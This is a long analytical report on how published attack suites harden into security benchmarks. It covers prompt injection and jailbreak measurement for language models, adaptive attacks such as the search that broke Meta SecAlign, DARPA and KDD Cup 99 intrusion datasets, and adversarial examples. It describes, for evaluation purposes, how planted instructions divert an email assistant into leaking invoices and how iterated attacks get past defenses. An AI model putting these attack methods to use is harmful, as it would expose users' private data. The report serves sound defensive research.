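# How released attack suites become benchmarks for AI defenses, and whether they narrow the research

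## What attack harnesses are and how one becomes a benchmark

An attack harness is released software that runs a set of attacks against a computer system and scores the outcome. Researchers who find a way to break a system usually publish a paper, and many also release their code and data so that others can repeat the result. People who build defenses then run the same code to test their work. Once enough of them have done this, the release has become a benchmark, a shared test with fixed data and scoring that readers use to compare methods across papers.

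This has happened in network security, in image recognition and, since 2023, with language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. A shared benchmark makes results from different laboratories comparable. But defenses may come to fit the published attacks better than attacks invented later, and researchers may end up studying little besides the published attacks.

### The terms, with an email assistant as the example

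Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads its customers' email and can send replies. A researcher discovers that if a stranger hides instructions in an ordinary-looking message, the assistant sometimes forwards private invoices to the stranger. This is called prompt injection, an attack that diverts a model from the user's task by planting instructions in data the model reads.

The researcher writes a hundred such messages, which make up the attack suite. The harness is the program that feeds them to the assistant, monitors the outgoing mail and counts the stolen invoices. A defense is any change that makes attacks harder, such as a filter for suspicious messages. If 30 of the 100 messages still work after the company adds this filter, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%.

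That figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants invoices and can send email but cannot touch the company's computers. It also matters a great deal how much the attacker knows about the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have complete knowledge of the model's internals, those who see only its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, and those who see only the final text. A filter might work well against attackers who see only the text and fail against the other two kinds.

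*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published success rate is usually the share of attack goals achieved, and that papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. It gives the example of two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot, which means getting it to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. The reported rates were 89% and 31% on the same model, but the first method used the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second had only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

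The scoring can mislead too. Most harnesses for language models use an automatic judge to decide whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Three uses of one release

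A released attack suite starts out as a tool for measuring defenses. One example is CleverHans, a free library of attacks that produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) makes a good case for sharing such a tool. If every laboratory writes its own version of an attack, a high score may indicate a strong defense or merely a badly written attack, and a shared implementation removes that doubt.

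The same report recommends a second use, as training data. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while they train the model and have it learn from both ordinary and attacked inputs. The CleverHans version minimizes the average of the model's error on the two. The makers of the email filter could similarly train it on the hundred released messages. They would probably get a better filter, but they could no longer use those messages to measure how well it handles new ones, because a filter trained on all hundred can score perfectly on them and still fail on others.

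The release can also become a target that authors optimize for, even when nobody trains on it. A developer tests a version of the filter, looks at the score, changes something and tests again. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) quotes a 1973 textbook that called this "training on the testing data". The book also shows that if k systems are fixed in advance and tested on n items drawn at random, the largest error in the measured scores grows no faster than √(log k / n). If the designer instead chooses each system after seeing the previous scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). For a hundred versions, ignoring constants, that is nearly five times as large. This is a worst case, and errors in ordinary machine learning have mostly stayed well below it, but a developer can get closer to it without doing anything that looks like cheating.

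Claims about CleverHans show how easily people confuse these uses. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) told an audience that benchmarking with the library would assure them that their model was "robust to the best known attacks". Papernot and colleagues wrote that a high benchmark score "corresponds to a robust model". The second claim isn't limited to known attacks, and most of the problems with attack benchmarks come from omitting that limit.

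### The path to standard status

An attack suite can become a benchmark without anyone designating it as one. Some benchmarks begin as official tests, such as the 1998 intrusion detection evaluations by DARPA, the US defense research agency, but they usually begin as an attack paper with a link to its code. The released suite contains whatever the attackers needed to demonstrate their attack. For example, the email researcher may have chosen invoices because they are easy to count.

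Other people then use the release because it is free and it runs. Hardt and Recht describe something similar with the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that the doctoral student David Aha put online in 1987. A colleague recalled that researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) compares such datasets to the fruit fly in biology, which laboratories favor partly because it is cheap, available and easy to handle.

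Next, other papers start using the release as a baseline. Once one paper has reported a 30% success rate on the hundred messages, anyone who wants to claim an improvement has to run the same messages under the same settings. Papernot and colleagues advised researchers who compare against earlier results to use the version of CleverHans that produced those results, and said only those making no such comparison should prefer the newest version. This advice is sound, but it also keeps old attacks in use after better ones exist.

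By this stage, reviewers expect authors to run the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which the case for a new method rests largely on beating the best previous score. An author who leaves out the usual benchmark has to explain why. It is hard to measure how strongly reviewers enforce this expectation for attack benchmarks, since most referee reports are confidential.

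Companies are the last to adopt a benchmark, and they do so unevenly. Denton and colleagues observe that researchers move between universities and industry and take their datasets with them. VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of four large AI developers and found that Anthropic reported results on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, while Meta used AgentDojo, a benchmark from academic researchers. OpenAI reported an internal test built on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafetyPrompts* that model releases use only a small fraction of the available safety datasets.

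Denton and colleagues argue that once a dataset is established, its users tend to forget the particular circumstances of its creation and to treat it as neutral. In the email example, people would by now cite a suite about stolen invoices as the test of "resistance to prompt injection", and few of them would remember that it contains no attack that deletes a file.

### Static evaluation and adaptive attack

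In a static evaluation, the tester uses attacks that somebody wrote before the defense existed and that nobody changes in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against the particular defense under test. The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let s(a, d) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defense d, and let a₁ to aₙ be the released attacks. Then

static ASR of d = [s(a₁, d) + s(a₂, d) + … + s(aₙ, d)] / n

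worst-case ASR of d = the largest value of s(a, d) over all attacks a that the threat model allows

The lower the worst-case rate, the more robust the defense. The static rate is an average, and an average can't exceed the maximum, so the static rate is a lower bound on the worst-case rate as long as the released attacks fall within the threat model. A poor static score therefore proves that a defense is weak, but a good one doesn't prove that it is robust. Nobody can compute the worst-case rate, because nobody can list every possible attack, so an adaptive evaluation searches for attacks that raise this bound. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best evidence an experiment can provide for a defense is that a determined effort failed to break it.

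A filter that blocks 98 of the 100 released messages has a static ASR of 2%. But if an attacker writes new messages with this filter in mind, and each revision has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that twenty revisions all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The attacker therefore has about an 88% chance of success within twenty tries. Seven tries are enough to make success more likely than not.

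Both figures are for the same filter, and they differ for two reasons. Novel attacks raise the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 10%. Repetition has a larger effect, since even at 2% per attempt, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed about a third of the time. A conventional error bar on the static result would not have revealed this risk. The 95% interval for 2 successes in 100 is about 0.2% to 7%, but it covers only single attempts with messages like those hundred.

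This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, that every revision has the same 10% chance whatever happened to the ones before it. Suppose instead that one customer in ten has an assistant that lets every revision through, and that the other nine are immune. An attacker who picks a customer at random then succeeds 10% of the time, whether they make one attempt or twenty. Real targets lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that for any one request the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as the simple formula predicts, but that the average over many requests can shrink much more slowly because some requests are far harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the slower rate, in which the average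 probability that all N tries at a request fail falls roughly as N^(−α). A small α means that many requests almost never succeed.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a single attempt.

| Attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent | Measured |
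| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

In one test described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the safety document issued with the model), an adaptive attack tool succeeded against the model's coding agent 0.3% of the time on a single attempt and 10.0% of the time when it had 200 attempts to refine its attack. If the attempts had been independent, as the formula assumes, the second figure would have been 45%. An attacker who learns from failures could in principle do better than the formula, since each revision would have a higher chance than the last, but this one did worse. The 88% in the filter example is therefore an illustration and not a forecast. The single-attempt figure is still a bad guide to what a persistent attacker can do, since the success rate over 200 attempts was more than thirty times higher in this test.

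The gap is far wider for some defenses. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a search that kept rewriting its attacks based on the model's responses.

### Overfitting by a defense and narrowing of a field

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reports that critics of benchmarks complain both that researchers overfit to the tests and that the tests promote narrow research objectives. These complaints concern different things and call for different evidence, though people often conflate them.

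A defense overfits a benchmark when it scores well because it fits the known test attacks, without a matching gain against others. Showing this requires a second set of attacks that the developers could not have used, with the same threat model, the same number of attempts and about the same strength. It also requires an undefended system as a control, because a lower score on new attacks is weak evidence by itself. Hardt and Recht describe what happened when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks by the original procedure. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that had led on the old test generally led on the new one too, which would be surprising if years of tuning had only fitted them to the old test. Stronger evidence of overfitting would be a defense losing much of its advantage over the undefended system when the attacks are new.

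By that standard, the Meta SecAlign result does not settle the question of overfitting. The search attack was new, but it was also stronger and had feedback from its target, and any of these differences could account for part of the rise from 2% to 96%. The result does show that the static score was no guide to robustness.

Field-level narrowing means that researchers in a field work mainly on the attacks and threat models in their shared benchmarks. No experiment on a single defense can show this. Showing it requires counting the benchmarks and threat models used in many papers over several years, and checking whether the range shrank after a benchmark became widely used. Heavy use of one benchmark isn't enough, since researchers may focus on a problem because it is the most important one. There must also be some sign that they neglected attacks that mattered, such as a kind of attack that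 criminals were using but hardly any papers tested against.

Overfitting and narrow research can each occur without the other. For example, every email filter in the literature might block new invoice-stealing messages as well as it blocks the old ones. No filter would then be overfitting, but the research would still be narrow if nobody studied messages that delete files.

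## Intrusion detection datasets, 1998 to 2026

Network security had a shared attack benchmark long before language models existed. It tested intrusion detection systems, software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Signature-based systems search for patterns that known attacks leave behind. Anomaly-based systems model normal activity and flag departures from it, so in principle they can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Both kinds miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, and an analyst has to investigate each false alarm. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues judged in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable, however many attacks it detects.

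To measure both kinds of error, a tester needs a recording of network traffic with every attack labeled. Researchers in the mid-1990s had no such recording to share. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, made one. The laboratory first considered recording a working US Air Force base while attacking some of the base's own machines. No commander would have welcomed this, the recording would have exposed passwords and private email, and real intruders might have been hiding in the supposedly normal traffic. The laboratory then considered removing the sensitive material from real traffic and inserting attacks afterwards, but nobody could reliably clean that much data, and the insertions might have left traces that gave the attacks away. It finally built an imitation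 base on an isolated network, where it could launch any attack and publish everything.

### The DARPA evaluations

DARPA paid for the work, which was modeled on its yearly speech-recognition evaluations. Lippmann and colleagues credited those evaluations with rapid technical progress, partly because shared recordings had made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. But recorded attacks go out of date faster than recorded speech, because attackers change their methods to defeat detectors, while people don't change how they speak to defeat a speech recognizer. Lincoln's plan to run a new evaluation every year allowed for this to some extent.

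According to Lippmann (1999), the designers examined four months of data from Hanscom Air Force Base and more than 50 other bases. They then wrote programs that imitated the secretaries, programmers and managers of a fictional base called Eyrie. The programs edited documents, compiled code, browsed copies of public websites and exchanged email, some of it generated from the word-pair statistics of about 10,000 real messages. Modified software made a few computers appear on the network as thousands. Lincoln Laboratory attacked three UNIX machines and a router, and spent between a week and a month preparing each attack.

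The attacks fell into four classes. Denial-of-service attacks overload or crash a machine. In remote-to-local attacks, someone without an account on a machine gains access to it over the network, and in user-to-root attacks, someone with an ordinary account takes full control of the machine. Probes scan a network for weaknesses.

In 1998 six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, then searched for attacks in two further weeks without labels. The nine weeks contained more than 300 instances of 38 attack types, some of which appeared only in the test weeks. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of attacks of the types they had seen in training, but missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues,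 later put detection in those two classes at about 80% for old types and less than 25% for new ones, even if the systems were allowed many false alarms. This first large benchmark in the field measured the gap between known and new attacks, and its designers urged researchers to work on closing it.

The second evaluation, in 1999, concentrated on that gap. Eight sites took part, with three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data containing more than 200 instances of 58 attack types. Lincoln added a Windows NT machine and attacks from inside the base, and it included only a few of the new attacks in the training data. It also designed stealthy attacks to get past the kind of network-based system it had tested in 1998. This was a mild form of adaptive attack, aimed at a family of defenses instead of at each one. Ten of the 58 types escaped every system. Lippmann and colleagues analyzed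 each miss, and one cause was that signatures written for old attacks did not match new ones.

Lincoln also published the recordings. By the time of the second report, more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 data and used it to develop research and commercial systems and to train security analysts. Once the test weeks and their answers were public, anyone could tune a detector on attacks that had originally been a surprise, so the yearly test became a static one.

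### KDD Cup 99

Most later researchers used the 1998 traffic as a table, which Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues had converted from the network recording. The organizers of the KDD data mining conference used it for their annual contest in 1999. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues describe its contents in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*. Each row is one connection between two computers, with 41 features and a label, either "normal" or the name of an attack. The training file has 4,898,431 rows and the test file 311,027. Some features describe the connection itself. Others count recent activity, such as connections to the same machine in the past two seconds. A second version of these counts covers the past 100 connections, to catch slow scans as well. The rest come from the content of the traffic, such as the number of failed logins. The training file covers 24 attack types,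 and 14 more appear only in the test file.

A data-mining researcher could load this table and train a classifier without knowing anything about networks, which helps explain its popularity. Lippmann and colleagues wrote that the contest's 24 entrants achieved high performance on "a constrained intrusion detection task". The task was severely constrained because the table has only features computed from network traffic, and a researcher cannot trace a row back to its packets to devise a better feature. The original data also included audit logs and disk records from the attacked machines, and in the 1999 evaluation, systems that used such records were the best at detecting user-to-root attacks on one of the operating systems.

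The conversion also changed the unit of counting from attacks to connections. McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* cites a tally of the 1998 attacks: 114 user-to-root, 99 denial-of-service, 64 probes and 34 remote-to-local. In the KDD training file, those few hundred attacks became 3.9 million rows, or 80% of the total, because a single flooding attack can open a very large number of connections. Two flooding attacks alone make up over 71% of the test file. A user-to-root attack normally takes only one connection, so the class with the most attacks in 1998 became one of the rarest in the table. A classifier could miss every user-to-root attack with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) confirmed that the imbalance makes common classifiers worse at detecting user-to-root and remote-to-local attacks,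 the two rare classes, which are also among the most harmful.

### McHugh's critique and Lincoln's own account

John McHugh's 2000 article, the first long critique of the DARPA evaluations, mainly criticized their simulated harmless traffic. False alarms can come only from harmless traffic, so a false alarm rate measured on simulated traffic is informative only if detectors react to it as they would to real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory said the two were similar but published no test of this. McHugh pointed out that real networks are full of odd packets from faulty software that look suspicious but aren't hostile, and he found no sign that the simulation included them.

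McHugh also measured the traffic on four of the training days and found rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. Lippmann and colleagues replied, in effect, that the simulated rates matched what they had measured on a small base in 1998 and kept the files small enough to download. But Lincoln Laboratory reported false alarms per day, and that number rises with traffic. McHugh estimated that it might be ten to a hundred times higher on faster networks. Ten false alarms a day would then become a hundred to a thousand, the range that Lippmann and colleagues considered unusable.

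The evaluators took the idea of a yearly contest from speech recognition, and McHugh traced their practice of counting false alarms per unit of time to word-spotting, the branch of that field in which Lincoln's team had worked. The measure made some sense there because customers wanted to know how many alarms a listener would have to handle, and McHugh guessed that people speak at a fairly steady rate. Network traffic has no steady rate, so the measure suits it less well.

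McHugh also objected to the four attack classes because they describe the attacker's goal and give little information about what a detector can observe. Denial-of-service attacks in the evaluation included malformed packets that crash a machine's networking software, floods of email, and attacks that fill up the list of running programs. To a detector, these have almost nothing in common, so a "denial of service" score measures how often a system caught a mix of dissimilar attacks with the same purpose. McHugh suggested grouping attacks by the layer of the network software they exploit, so that developers would at least know where to look. KDD Cup 99 kept the four classes.

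In another of McHugh's examples, a benchmark put pressure on the design of defenses. Lincoln plotted curves of detection against false alarms, which required each system to attach a degree of confidence to its alarms. Many systems could report only whether they had found a pattern. Before the 1999 round, the evaluators asked researchers to report intermediate values, and someone suggested that a system that had seen the first of four steps in an attack could report it with a confidence of 0.25. McHugh objected that this was like claiming to recognize "abcd" in "acbd" with 50% confidence. The request suited statistical detectors and made pattern matchers look crude, regardless of how well they worked on a real network.

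McHugh was critical, but he had reason to be cautious because he relied on a thin public record. He often showed that Lincoln hadn't demonstrated a claim, but not that the claim was false. When he asked whether the artificial setting mattered, he answered, "Perhaps and perhaps not." He also called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison that he knew of.

In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory listed the limits of the 1999 test: a simple network, few victim machines, low traffic, simple scoring, and a set of attacks that was "reasonable, but not exhaustive". They had intended the test to compare technical approaches, not to certify finished products. They also raised a limit that McHugh had not stressed. The test used recorded traffic, which can't respond, so it couldn't evaluate a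 system that queries other machines or changes the network in reaction to an attack. Researchers working on such defenses could not use the standard test at all, which is one way a benchmark can unintentionally narrow a field.

By then more than 160 sites had downloaded the data. Lincoln then built LARIAT, a test bed that researchers could install in their own laboratories. Users could set the amount and type of background traffic, choose and schedule attacks, then change any of these settings and rerun the test. In this report's terms, LARIAT was an attack harness that generated fresh data, and it would have answered several of the criticisms. But it needed a network of machines to run on, while researchers using KDD Cup 99 needed only one file.

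Despite all this, there was a good case for the recordings. Before 1998, researchers had to attack live machines under private conditions, and others could seldom repeat the results because the background traffic was confidential. The DARPA data let researchers run different methods on identical traffic. Outsiders could also find the data's flaws because it was published.

### A detector that read one byte

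Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, tested a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examined only packets sent to open a connection to the base, and only one byte of each. During training, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During the test, it raised an alarm when an unrecorded value appeared, unless another unrecorded value had appeared within the past minute.

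They picked promising bytes using only the data that the original participants had received in advance, and ran the detector on the test weeks. The best choice was the third byte of the sender's internet address, with which the detector found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) and raised 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the real evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, when allowed 100 false alarms.

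The reason was that the simulated internet had so few addresses. In the training weeks, about 50,000 connection requests came from only 29 addresses. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses in about 210,000 requests, and nearly half of those addresses appeared only once. Lincoln launched its attacks from addresses outside the familiar group, so an unfamiliar address in the simulation usually belonged to an attacker. Many of the detected attacks were against public web and mail servers, which regularly receive connections from new addresses in normal use.

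Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated recordings with equal lengths of traffic from the university server and repeated the test. The same detector found no attacks and raised no alarms. The real traffic had presumably filled in all the missing values during training, so no value in the test was new to the detector.

Mahoney and Chan also tested three serious anomaly detectors on the mixed traffic. The detectors caught fewer attacks than before, but their reasons forflagging them were more plausible. This is better evidence than most comparisons of old and new tests provide, because only the harmless traffic changed, so harder attacks can't explain the drop. The detectors had fitted the unnaturally tidy background traffic rather than the known attacks, so this isn't quite benchmark overfitting in the sense used earlier. Mahoney and Chan thought that Lincoln had simulated the attacks mostly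 correctly and that individual simulated machines behaved realistically, but that there were too few of them. The real traffic contained 807 kinds of web client, including one that misspelled "Connection" with three n's, while the simulation contained five.

Their real traffic came from a single server, two or three years after the simulation, so the exact numbers would differ elsewhere. But the one-byte detector's result didn't depend on that traffic. The detector matched the leading systems on the field's main test without using any knowledge of attacks, so a good score on that test was no longer evidence that a detector would work on a real network.

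Mahoney and Chan proposed keeping the labeled attacks and adding real background traffic. Mahoney released the detectors and a scoring program through Florida Tech so that others could repeat the tests. But each laboratory would mix in its own private traffic, which would again make results from different laboratories hard to compare.

### Brugger's letter

By 2007 security researchers had largely stopped trusting the DARPA data, but data-mining researchers were still publishing results on KDD Cup 99. Brugger (2007) asked them to stop in a letter to their newsletter, *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*. He wanted everyone to abandon the dataset, websites that hosted it to display a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone. Several security researchers had told him they already rejected papers based only on the DARPA data. One conference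 reviewer had told him that his own study of the DARPA data might have had some value five years earlier, "but not much now".

Brugger's main evidence was another artifact that Mahoney and Chan had studied. Every packet carries a time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Brugger wrote that all malicious packets in the DARPA data had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all harmless ones had 127 or 254. The attacks probably passed through one more router than the ordinary traffic did. Brugger's "all" is too strong, because Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector found only 24 of the 177 attacks when set to read this field.

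A bigger gap in the argument is that Mahoney and Chan studied the 1999 recordings, while KDD Cup 99 comes from those of 1998. Tavallaee and colleagues also noted that none of the table's 41 features depends on the fields in which the artifacts appeared, so a classifier trained on the table could not have exploited them. The case against KDD Cup 99 therefore depends more on McHugh's older objection that nobody had shown the background traffic to be realistic, which also applies to the table. Brugger himself thought the DARPA data were still useful for checking whether a system detects known attacks, but he considered any false alarm rate measured on them meaningless.

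His letter describes a division between two research communities. Reviewers at security conferences knew the history of the data. Data-mining researchers mostly wanted to show that a new algorithm worked on a practical problem, and they had a convenient table of data from a respectable source. Denton and colleagues' point about users forgetting how a dataset came about applies especially when the dataset moves to a different field.

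### Duplicate rows and NSL-KDD

Two years later Tavallaee and colleagues found faults in the table that were unrelated to the simulation. Most of its rows were exact copies of others.

| Rows in KDD Cup 99 | Original | Without duplicates | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training file, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training file, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Test file, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
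| Test file, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

Attacks make up 80% of the training file, but only 24% once duplicate rows are removed. The duplicates give enormous weight to a few flood attacks, so a classifier's score can rise or fall by many points depending on how it labels a single repeated row. A support vector machine, a standard method, scored only 65% on the original test file, largely because it misclassified one of the most frequent rows. It scored higher when Tavallaee and colleagues tested it on a set without duplicates.

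They also trained seven ordinary classifiers three times each, on different random samples of 50,000 training rows, and tested the resulting 21 classifiers on every row in both files. All 21 correctly classified 98% of the training rows and 87% of the test rows. Published papers were reporting detection rates of 98% with false alarms at 1%, but many of them had drawn their test data from the training file, where off-the-shelf software with default settings was already almost perfect. With so many duplicates, a random split also puts copies of the same connection on both sides, so a program that memorized its training data would do well. Researchers who tested this way also never used the 14 attack types that the organizers had reserved for the test, which were the only part of KDD Cup 99 that measured detection of new attacks.

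Tavallaee and colleagues released a corrected version called NSL-KDD. They removed the duplicates and then sampled the remaining rows, favoring those that many of the 21 classifiers had got wrong. The result has 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows, few enough for everyone to use the whole set. Papers had been using different samples of the original, which made their results harder to compare. Engen, Vincent and Phalp (2011), in *Exploring Discrepancies in Findings Obtained with the KDD Cup '99 Data Set*, found that differences between the publicly available subsets were among the causes of conflicting results in the literature, a problem that a shared dataset is supposed to prevent.

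NSL-KDD removed duplicate records and made the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic. It rates a record as difficult if seven methods tended to misclassify it, which may have little to do with how dangerous or common the attack is. The traffic still comes from the 1998 simulation of an Air Force base. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that some of the problems McHugh had identified remained and that the data might not represent real networks, but they released it because there were so few public alternatives.

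### The gap between papers and deployment

Tavallaee and colleagues had started by asking why few commercial products used anomaly detection when papers reported near-perfect results. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson took up the same question in 2010, and Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) summarize their answer in *Network Intrusion Datasets*. Network operators were reluctant to adopt machine learning because errors do more harm than in most other applications, traffic varies enormously, and analysts can't tell what has happened from an alarm that only marks traffic as unusual. Evaluation was also difficult, partly for lack of good data. The benchmarks were thus one of several causes of the limited adoption.

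Accuracy figures from KDD Cup 99 don't show how many of a detector's alarms would be false where attacks are rare, because most of the traffic in the dataset is hostile. Tavallaee and colleagues quoted figures from the literature of 98% detection and a 1% false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged). In the KDD training file, which has four attack rows for every normal one, about 99.7% of the alarms from a detector with those figures would be correct. If harmless connections outnumbered attacks by 100 to one, the same detector would raise 100 false alarms for every 98 true ones. At 10,000 to one, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 98 true ones, and an analyst who investigated a hundred alarms would find about one attack.

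Goldschmidt and Chudá report that even in the early 2020s only a fraction of the teams monitoring real networks relied on machine learning.

### CICIDS2017 and other replacements

Researchers did produce alternatives. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets of network attacks and found that 51 contained data collected since 2020. CICIDS2017 is the most widely used in recent security research. It comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick, where Tavallaee and colleagues made NSL-KDD. It belongs to a family of datasets whose normal traffic comes from scripts that follow profiles of typical users, a method the DARPA evaluations pioneered.

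CICIDS2017 also had errors. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that dataset creators usually label traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and the victim, so any harmless data the two machines exchange during that period is labeled as an attack too. Liu and colleagues and Flood and colleagues found mislabeled entries in several popular datasets. Converting packets into summary records also introduces faults, including missing values, duplicated entries and features that are always zero. A detector trained on wrong labels learns the mistakes, and if the test labels contain the same mistakes, repeating them counts as correct.

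Fixes for CICIDS2017 are available, but most of the CICIDS2017 papers that Goldschmidt and Chudá identified relied on the original version, which has known errors. The same had happened earlier with KDD Cup 99. Researchers keep using the flawed data because they need to compare their results with earlier ones, as with old versions of CleverHans.

Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues showing that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets don't resemble real ones, because they either fail to disrupt their target or assume an unrealistic setup. They also cite an estimate by Hindy and colleagues that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. Researchers who use only public data can't study the rest, which could narrow the field's research. This doesn't prove that anyone neglected those attacks, because researchers often collect their own data.

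The harmless traffic is still mostly artificial. In 71% of the 89 datasets, all of it comes from staged activity on test networks, and only 17% use purely real traffic. Some creators use simple traffic generators, and Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that the monotonous output makes attacks easy to pick out and leads researchers to overestimate their detectors. Mahoney and Chan had demonstrated the same problem two decades earlier. Privacy is the main obstacle to using real traffic, as it was for Lincoln in 1998.

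### Who still uses the KDD data

Many surveys still rank KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD as the most popular datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá got a very different result when they looked only at leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. They found 45 relevant papers, most of which used several datasets.

| Dataset | Papers, out of 45 |
| --- | --- |
| CICIDS2017 | about 13 (29%) |
| NSL-KDD | 3 |
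| KDD Cup 99 | 1 |

They offer two explanations for the difference. Other surveys go back as far as 2008 and count papers from publications of every rank, whereas reviewers at the leading conferences are stricter and know the faults of the old data, so both counts can be right. The division Brugger saw between security conferences and data-mining journals appears to have become one between the top security conferences and everyone else. The sample of 45 papers is small, and it doesn't measure the quality of the thousands of other papers in other respects. But it suggests that criticism can end the use of a benchmark where reviewers enforce it, and that researchers elsewhere can keep using the benchmark for decades.

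Researchers who publish at the leading conferences have not settled on a successor to KDD Cup 99. More of the 45 papers used data that their authors had collected for the purpose than used any public dataset, and most of those authors didn't share it. Their tests may well suit their problems better than KDD Cup 99 would have, but other researchers can't repeat them. The same was true before 1998, when each laboratory had its own private test.

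One remedy would be to train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another, which would expose methods that had learned the quirks of a single test network. This is awkward because some datasets provide 10 to 15 features for each connection and others more than 100, so a detector trained on one often can't run on another. Sarhan and colleagues proposed a common set of 43 features, but Goldschmidt and Chudá report that the field has not agreed on any standard.

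The old data is easy to get. The University of New Brunswick lets anyone copy and redistribute NSL-KDD if they cite the dataset and the paper by Tavallaee and colleagues, so each new user adds to the dataset's citations. The German research institute FKIE notes in its dataset catalogue that the original download no longer works, and directs readers to an unofficial copy on an individual's GitHub page.

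## Adversarial-example defenses and the attacks they were tested on, 2013 to 2018

Intrusion detection researchers needed recordings of attacks, which went out of date. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could instead use a program to compute fresh attacks for any model, and their shared tests were collections of such programs. But a defense could make these programs fail without making the model any harder to fool.

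The work began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled correctly. They searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would produce a wrong label of their choice. With changes a person could hardly see, they got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

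The changes harmed accuracy far more than random noise did. On handwritten digits, altering the pixels by about 6% of their range reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so an attacker could prepare them without access to the target network.

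### The small-change rule

In most later papers, the attacker receives an image from the test set and may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, written ε (epsilon). On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a common limit was 0.3 for MNIST, a dataset of small gray handwritten digits, and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Some papers limited the total change to the image instead.

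In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the limit on how much an attack may change an image by the precision of digital images. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per pixel and discards anything finer, so a classifier shouldn't change its answer because of differences too small to store. The limits in common use were much larger than this precision, but they also made attacks easier to score, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If the original image shows a 7, every image close enough to it should also show a 7. A program can therefore score an attack without a person checking the result, and without the error-prone automatic judges that language-model harnesses later needed.

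### FGSM and PGD on four pixels

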